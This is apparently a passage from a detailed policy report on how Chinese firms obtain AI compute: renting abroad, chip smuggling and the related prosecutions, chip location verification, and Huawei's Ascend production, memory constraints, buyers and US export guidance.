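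Tan also argues that the rentals make H200 licences less valuable in bargaining. Washington hoped to use the licences to win concessions, but Beijing could be lukewarm about them because its companies were renting better chips in Malaysia.

Some of his counterarguments are weaker than others. One is that individual leases are small. He says INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a leading model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be true of the largest American models, but the chips have about the same peak computing power as 5,200 H100s. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's own training run, they could pre-train a model like V3 in about three weeks.

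The intelligence argument is better, but it applies mainly to American cloud providers. US agencies can legally collect information about foreigners from these companies, so Chinese developers who rent machines from them might reveal what they are building. Most known leases, though, are with British, Japanese, Singaporean or Indonesian operators, over which the agencies have weaker authority.

China could retaliate. When the United States extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which are used in magnets. China makes 93% of the world's magnets. The Chinese government has called the November rule "economic coercion", though it had announced no comparable response by early December. Opponents of the rule also fear that data centres in Southeast Asia will switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. China currently has few chips to spare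 for export, so this is more of a concern for the end of the decade.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, estimates how two US policies would affect the ratio of American to Chinese compute. In the first scenario, Washington directs Chinese customers to the big American cloud companies, where it can monitor them and cut off their access. The ratio is then seven in 2027 and falls to between three and five by 2030. In the second, Washington closes remote access, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the 2027 ratio doubles from six to twelve.

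Rhodium does not separate the effect of renting from that of the other two measures. As a rough guide, if rentals supply a third of China's compute, as IFP estimates, losing them all would raise a sixfold compute lead over China to ninefold. In the strict scenario, the lead in 2030 ranges from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mostly on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

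## Chips that reach China without a licence

Smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI compute, and well above the 378,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese firms bought legally as A800s, H800s and H20s. The evidence about who uses the smuggled chips is much weaker. The guilty pleas so far have come from middlemen, and the claims about Alibaba and DeepSeek come mostly from unnamed sources.

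Smuggled chips usually pass through a third country. A company there buys servers, supposedly for its own use, and sends them on to China, where dealers resell them. The export breaks US law, but selling the chips inside China is legal, so many dealers advertise openly and reporters can count the dealers.

### Estimates based on dealers

In 2023, the best guess of researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, was that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would be smuggled into China that year. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

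Their model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Journalists supplied much of the evidence: the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores the next month. Epoch AI, which reused the model, gives a 90% range of 38 to 150 dealers and a 95% range of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give:

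75 dealers × 1,560 chips a year ≈ 118,000 chips

That is fairly close to the published median. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per dealer. The top of that range is 59 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of dealers. If both quantities are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), sales per dealer account for about 86% of the variance. Under that assumption, combining the two ranges gives 19,000 to 750,000 chips, almost the same as the study's own range.

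The evidence on sales per dealer is anecdotal. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Many of the sellers in the Wall Street Journal's report had only dozens of chips. Dealers have reason to exaggerate, and several may be offering the same stock, which would make the estimate too high. But counting dealers leaves out companies that arrange their own imports, so the estimate could also be too low.

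In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. Epoch converts this to about 24,000 chips, assuming just over half were B200s. That is lower than the CNAS median estimate for 2024, which works out to 35,000 chips a quarter, but of similar size. The newspaper's figure covers only the sales its reporters could trace.

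### Estimates based on missing chips

Epoch also added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and 89% of it comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed.

Epoch lowers this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the total to account for undetected smuggling, and this adjustment affects the estimate most. Its median assumption is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, which multiplies the total by four. A detection rate of 10% would multiply it by ten, and a rate of 80% by only 1.25. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch drew on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

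This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch's version of the dealer method gives 700,000. The table compares Epoch's combined estimate with the others.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 |
| Financial Times, converted by Epoch AI | Three months of 2025 | 24,000 or more | 44,000 or more |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
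| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates support one another less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk extended the figure from the CNAS study into 2025 and Epoch took its 2024 dealer numbers from the same study. The lower end of Epoch's range is the easiest to defend, because it is close to the total that prosecutors and reporters have already alleged.

### What prosecutors have proved

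The clearest convictions come from Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation based in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Department of Justice says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s in about seven months. One order was for 2,400 chips at $55.6 million, about $23,000 each, according to court documents described by The Wire China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, says prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, with conspiracy.

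The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a sales manager, a contractor and the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to send servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas in place of the missing servers.

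Prosecutors allege that most of the servers the company bought went to China, but $510 million is the only amount they specify. The Financial Times' $1 billion figure covers some of the same weeks, so this scheme could account for up to half of it.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported in April that Liaw had pleaded not guilty. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The sales manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

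Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so it has brought a fraud case instead. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Epoch's figures put the case at about 15,600 H100s worth $390 million. The servers went on to Malaysia, and the Singapore government said at the time that it did not know whether they had stayed there. By November 2026 four people faced charges and the investigation was continuing, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

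Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the US put on the Entity List in November, was under investigation but faced no reported charges. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch's model allows for none having been smuggled.

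Accounts of the US inquiry into Megaspeed conflict. According to Stanciuc (2026), the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Eight days later, the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. They said that Commerce had opened the case in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and that Justice had then taken the lead in a criminal investigation (Department of Justice, 2026). Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

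BIS justified the Entity List decision by citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's police are investigating the company separately.

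| Case | Main allegation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million of exports and attempted exports | Guilty pleas from Hsu and his company; charges against two others |
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion of purchases, at least $510 million of it diverted within weeks | One guilty plea; Liaw awaiting trial; charges against a third man |
| Singapore servers | Fraud against server suppliers | Charges against four people |
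| Megaspeed | Possible diversion of chips to China | Criminal investigation and Entity List; no reported charges |

### The claims about Alibaba and DeepSeek

Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Alibaba was one of several final customers for the Supermicro servers, and that the Southeast Asian buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI programme (*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). Prosecutors named neither company in the indictment, and US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing when the story appeared (Quartz, 2026). Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

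The Megaspeed listing brought Alibaba into a second dispute. One of the seven listed firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a Reuters report cited by Bot Mutiny. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its reputation.

The claims about DeepSeek became more specific during 2025. In June an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to get more. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia called the idea "farfetched" and said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme, but that it follows up any tip.

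In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government got this information. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

The quantity is plausible. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's own training run, 3,000 B200s could pre-train a model like V3 in about 16 days, and that many chips would be about 1% of what Epoch estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. But the public evidence is weak. The newspaper's sources and the official may have relied on the same information, and neither claim came with documents that outsiders could check. DeepSeek also had a lawful stock of older chips and could have rented Blackwells abroad without breaking US rules, so the strength of its models does not show that it used smuggled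 chips.

### What buyers give up

Smuggled chips are expensive. Two of the deals in Epoch's data were worth $120 million for 2,400 H100s and $230 million for 4,800, or roughly $50,000 a chip, about twice the manufacturer's price. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800, $50,000 would rent a comparable chip for almost three years, including electricity. While large-scale renting abroad was legal, smuggled chips therefore made most sense for buyers that had to keep their data in China or could not find a foreign operator willing to serve them. The November 2026 rule on remote access may push more firms towards smugglers.

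Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems, Martin Cid Magazine reported. A small repair trade has developed in response. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen firms in Shenzhen that specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, including banned ones. Going without a warranty may be tolerable for a single server, since High-Flyer's engineers saw very few faults that required returning an A100 to its maker. It is riskier with the newest systems, which combine dozens of chips and their cooling in a single rack.

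Large clusters are harder to build this way. They work best with identical servers and matching network equipment, which a buyer who collects a few hundred chips at a time from different dealers may not get. But if prosecutors are right about the Supermicro servers, some of the trade was far larger. At the average price in Epoch's data, the $510 million of servers held about 16,000 chips, eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Prosecutors have not said how many customers received the servers.

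### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to carry a means of verifying their location before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved or tampered with a chip.

A trusted server can verify a chip's location by timing its reply. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply does not reveal where the chip is, because network delays can also slow the reply of a nearby chip. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot locate a missing one.

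Even so, it would help with the kind of deception that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, because a replica has no key and cannot respond. It would help less with chips already sold without the feature, or with owners who extract the key or keep their machines off the network. Regulators could treat a failure to respond as grounds for an inspection, but some customers disconnect machines for good security reasons. A chip in Malaysia would also pass the test even if a company in Beijing was renting it.

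Nvidia objects to building tracking or shutdown controls into its hardware, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Supporters of tracking reply that it does not require the ability to shut a chip down. A tracking requirement could also reduce Nvidia's lawful sales in China, where suspicion of such features had already hurt demand for the H20. In December 2025 the company said it had built optional location software, which helps honest owners keep track of their chips but which smugglers would not install.

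The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another US think tank, proposes controls on shipping instead. Its paper *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends certified distributors, approved freight companies and digital waybills. These measures need no change to the chip, but they depend on the seller and the first buyer keeping honest records. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that people at both of these companies worked together to falsify the records.

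## Which Chinese accelerators firms can buy, and how many

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 chips will have the combined peak speed of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Epoch expects Nvidia to ship this year. Chinese firms can get Ascend chips without an American licence and without renting from a foreign data centre operator, but they may have to wait, and many of the chips contain foreign parts.

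### The chips on sale

Huawei has three generations of Ascend accelerators in use. The 910B has one logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), and the 910C has two in one package. The 950 has two smaller dies and comes in two versions, the 950PR for processing prompts and the 950DT for training and text generation. The table lists the 910B at half the speed and bandwidth of the 910C, which is an assumption. The prices come from Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

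| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 750 | 64 | 1.6 | In use; probably little new production |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 | Over 110,000 yuan; sold out in August |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | Over 80,000 yuan |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | Over 250,000 yuan; due this quarter |
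| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | No sales to China |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | No shipments to China |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 | No licensed sales to China |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 17,500 | 288 | 22 | No licensed sales to China |

The 950 does 8-bit arithmetic more slowly than the older 910C because Huawei made its dies 40% smaller. But it handles 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not, and processes 4-bit numbers at 2,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast on 4-bit numbers. Epoch expects Nvidia's per-chip lead to grow to 17.5 times in 2027.

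With the same 70-billion-parameter model and a prompt of 4,000 tokens, a 950PR could process the prompt in about 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.9 for an H20, but would then need at least 44 milliseconds to generate each token of the answer, compared with 17.5. The H20 would therefore finish first if the answer were longer than about 50 tokens. The 950DT generates text as fast as the H20 and processes prompts more than three times as fast, making it the first Ascend chip to match or beat the H20 at both.

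The 950DT still falls well short of an H200, which has twice the arithmetic speed and 20% more bandwidth. It also costs more, at 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) compared with the roughly $27,000 that Reuters reported for an H200. That helps explain why Chinese firms ordered so many H200s. Epoch assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which would give it the same memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300. At $37,000, it offers little more than half as much.

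Reuters' sources said the price of the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, depending on the contract. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) put the increase at 60%. Both attributed the increase to scarce components, and Reuters pointed to memory in particular.

Several smaller companies also sell accelerators to anyone who wants them. (Baidu and Alibaba sell chips too, but design them mainly for their own needs.) The makers' own figures are patchy:

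| Supplier and chip | Published figures | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon 590 | No full specification | Cambricon's current flagship |
| Cambricon 690 (provisional name) | No full specification | Not launched by September; quoted price up 20–30% in two months |
| Hygon BW1000 | 64 gigabytes of memory | On sale |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second; 80 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes a second | On sale |
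| MetaX C600 | 144 gigabytes of memory | MetaX's prices have risen about as much as Cambricon's |
| Enflame L600 | 144 gigabytes at 3.6 terabytes a second | On sale; Tencent is Enflame's main customer |

According to its specifications, the S5000 matches the 950PR in speed and bandwidth but has less memory. Few independent tests of these chips exist, and it is hard to tell from specifications how well the software uses the hardware.

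### Joining hundreds of chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack with copper cables. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks, with optical connections between the racks. Each 910C can send about 400 gigabytes a second to the others, less than half the rate in Nvidia's rack. The machine is a supernode, meaning its chips can all exchange data at full speed and work almost as one computer.

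Supernodes suit mixture-of-experts models. When eight chips hold a whole such model, each has to store dozens of expert networks and fetch their parameters from memory. In a supernode, the operator can spread the experts out so that each die holds only one. Each die then reads less from memory and has more room for users' conversations, but the dies have to pass tokens to one another constantly, so the links between them matter a great deal.

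Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, tested this arrangement with DeepSeek-R1, a model of 671 billion parameters. They ran prompt processing and text generation on separate groups of chips and used 8-bit integers for the calculations. For generation they spread the experts over 320 dies, or 160 chips. These are the results per chip:

| Task | Limit on delay | Tokens a second per chip |
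|---|---|---|
| Processing 4,000-token prompts | – | 6,688 |
| Generating text | under 50 milliseconds a token | 1,943 |
| Generating text | under 15 milliseconds a token | 538 |

The faster each user wants an answer, the fewer users a chip can serve at once, so its total output falls by almost three-quarters between the last two rows.

Zuo and colleagues report 4.45 tokens a second for prompts and 1.29 for generation per trillion operations a second of peak arithmetic speed, both better than published results for the H100 and H800. This measure favours the Ascend 910C, which has nearly as much memory bandwidth as an H800 but only three-quarters of its arithmetic speed. Generation depends mainly on bandwidth, but the measure divides by arithmetic speed, so a chip can score higher while generating fewer tokens a second. Most of the paper's contributors work for Huawei, and the others work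 for SiliconFlow, a company that runs models on such machines. The results cover only inference.

This approach uses more electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 has about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed of an NVL72 but draws almost four times as much power, 559 kilowatts against 145. It therefore uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Running it continuously at that power would cost about $390,000 a year at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The 384 chips alone cost about $6.3 million at current prices, so the electricity bill is unlikely to deter a buyer that can get enough power.

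Huawei's next machines are much larger. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due this quarter, connects up to 8,192 chips, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole machine. The chips can't all communicate at full speed at once, because data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into this network. Epoch points out that the company does not publish how much data can cross from one half of the machine to the other, which would be a better guide to performance on large jobs.

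### What Huawei promised and what has arrived

In September 2025 Huawei published a three-year roadmap, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* described as its first official long-range plan for the Ascend series. Huawei has kept to the plan so far. The 950PR entered mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned, and in September 2026 Huawei still expected the 950DT in the fourth quarter. It has not said how many chips it has delivered.

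Huawei has since brought forward its next generation of chips, the Ascend 960. The training version, the 960DT, will come three quarters early, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 960DT should have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is twice the H200's bandwidth. A 4,096-chip supernode should reach 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 1,950 trillion per chip, close to the H200's speed.

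A launch date does not indicate how many chips will be available. At the same event, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie.

### Logic dies from SMIC and TSMC

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's new logic dies. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin.

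Its yield, the share of dies that work, is also lower. A flaw anywhere on a die can ruin it, so large dies fail more often. In the simplest model:

- Yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's phone chips, which measure 137 mm², come out working. With the same density of defects, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would give:

| | 910C die (665 mm²) | 950 die (400 mm²) |
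|---|---|---|
| Dies on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share that works | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies | 14 | 50 |
| Chips, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |

Smaller dies would give Huawei more than three times as many chips per wafer and more than twice the computing power, even though each chip would be slower. Actual yields are probably higher, because manufacturers can switch off faulty blocks and still sell the die.

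Even at these yields, SMIC has enough capacity to meet Huawei's needs. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would require 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month, before packaging losses. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. Phone chips and other accelerators compete for that capacity, but the 950s would need only about 6% of it.

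SMIC is also slow, so Huawei can't respond quickly to a surge in orders. JP Morgan estimates that about eight months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a packaged Ascend, compared with three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Until recently, Huawei relied heavily on dies from TSMC. Epoch says Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo that October, but Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had more than 2.9 million dies by then.

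Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was large enough to supply almost everything it shipped in 2024 and 2025. By Patel and colleagues' count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. These chips contain roughly 2 million dies, and making them would have used about 2.5 million if a fifth failed in packaging. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

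### Memory is the tighter limit

Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China has only begun to make in quantity. Most of what Huawei has used came from Samsung. BIS announced its restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. In that month, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate China's total stock at 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

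Epoch estimates how much of this was left at the start of 2026:

1. If Huawei received 80% of the stock, it had 10.4 million stacks.
2. It used about 7.6 million of them in late 2024 and in 2025, assuming that a fifth of the chips failed in packaging.
3. The other 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same losses.

Epoch raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory went into some of the 2025 chips and left more of the stockpile for 2026. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The table shows where the memory for this year's Ascends comes from, according to Epoch's median estimate. The last column gives the number of H100s with the same total memory bandwidth.

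| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100s with equal bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 360,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stored foreign HBM | 410,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 290,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 100,000 |

Half of this year's chips avoid the HBM shortage by using a different type of memory. Epoch infers from photographs and specifications that the 950PR uses memory similar to that in phones, which is easier to make than HBM but has less bandwidth. In 2025, Patel and colleagues judged such memory unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei has assigned the 950PR to the part of inference that depends least on bandwidth.

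This year's Ascends have a combined memory bandwidth equal to that of about 1.2 million H100s, compared with 1.8 million for the H20s that Chinese firms bought before April 2025. A year of Huawei's production therefore provides less capacity for generating text than those H20s do, although the Ascends have nearly four times the H20s' arithmetic speed.

The stored HBM will probably run out in 2026, leaving Chinese producers and smugglers as the remaining sources. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, barely more than this year. Even if Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would be only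 about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei says the 950 series uses memory it designed itself, but does not say who makes it or where. It also plans to present a new HBM design at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The new design will not add to supply until a factory can produce it in volume.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. A Shenzhen broker said the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, if a 960DT needs eight stacks, its memory would cost $32,000, almost as much as a complete 950DT. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules. The report relies on anonymous sources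 and gives no volumes, but if true, it would explain how Huawei could bring the 960DT forward while Chinese HBM is so scarce.

### Why the production estimates differ

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Analysts put the figure about four times as high.

| Source | Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
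| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Production capacity |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Chips shipped, including those with TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Chips produced, including those with TSMC dies |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including some already in stock |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Chips, with all types of memory |

The TSMC dies could explain much of the difference for 2025, because a count of chips made entirely in China would leave out most of what Huawei could assemble from its stockpile. This is a guess, since Kessler gave no breakdown. Patel and colleagues considered the figure of 200,000 far too low because SMIC could already produce more. The two high estimates are not independent, since Epoch uses SemiAnalysis data for parts of its model.

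Bloomberg's 2026 figure of 1.6 million is close to Epoch's, but it counts dies, includes inventory and relies on Huawei's own assumptions about yield, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, which carried the story. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that the same story gave a target of about 600,000 910Cs for 2026, roughly double the previous year's output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of Patel and colleagues' estimate.

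Epoch's forecast of 1.5 million chips agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship, but Huawei's revenue forecast seems low for that many chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips this year, or $8,000 per chip if it ships 1.5 million. Even the cheapest current model, the 950PR, cost about $8,900 at the start of the year. Perhaps Huawei gives large discounts, or keeps many chips for its own cloud and does not count them as sales. It may also ship fewer than Epoch expects.

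Cambricon could add a good deal to the national total. It aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*, but it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for HBM. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM this year.

### Who gets them

State-backed buyers adopted Huawei's Ascend chips early. In 2024 the state telecoms operator China Mobile tendered for nearly 8,000 AI servers, and companies that build servers around Ascends won most of the order. At eight accelerators per server, the full tender would need about 64,000 chips. Beijing's guidance on state-funded data centres now gives such buyers little choice but to buy Chinese chips.

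Huawei also has to decide how many chips to keep. Its cloud division opened an Ascend 950 cluster service in China on 30 September and scheduled a global launch for 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Renting lets smaller firms use a supernode they could not afford to buy, but makes them depend on a company that sells its own AI models. Huawei said in September that more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes were in place, but did not say who runs them. If each has 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs.

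Private AI firms have become large buyers too. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. They would cost about 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) at the current price, and their combined peak speed would equal that of about 80,000 H100s. The order is half of the 950DTs that Epoch estimates Huawei will make in 2026, so many of DeepSeek's chips will probably arrive in 2027 unless it gets priority over all other buyers.

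ByteDance spreads its purchases more widely. Reuters' sources said that Huawei is its largest domestic supplier, followed by Cambricon and then Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Shanghai company. In June, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026) described a reported plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar. By September, Iluvatar had doubled its planned deliveries for the year to 100,000 and was giving ByteDance chips it had set aside for its own use. Prioritizing ByteDance, its biggest customer, leaves Iluvatar with fewer chips for other buyers.

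The investment research firm Bernstein forecasts that Huawei will have more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%, according to Huxiu's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026). But Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips. The same article describes Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba ordering from Huawei while renting Nvidia chips abroad. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Chinese chips still cannot fully replace the H200.

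### The American warning about using Ascends

On 13 May 2025, BIS warned that anyone who uses a Huawei Ascend chip may be breaking US law. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on a rule that forbids people to buy, use, finance or service an item they know is involved in an export violation. The rule applies to items under US export jurisdiction, which BIS says probably include advanced Chinese chips because their makers likely used American design software or manufacturing equipment.

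BIS says a licence was probably needed for the designer to send its files to the factory, for the factory to send the finished chips back, and for any transaction involving a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei. If nobody obtained these licences, BIS presumes that the chips are the product of a violation, so a buyer should ask its supplier for proof of authorisation before using them. Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of access to American exports. BIS exempts only people who obtain a chip to analyse what it can do.

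The guidance names the 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but it also covers any other Chinese accelerator above the US thresholds. Huawei later renamed the 910D the 950DT, according to a post on the forum SemiWiki. The 950's total processing performance is 8,000, well over the threshold of 4,800, so the guidance covers both versions of the chip. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance applies to people outside the United States and that none of the usual licence exceptions is available.

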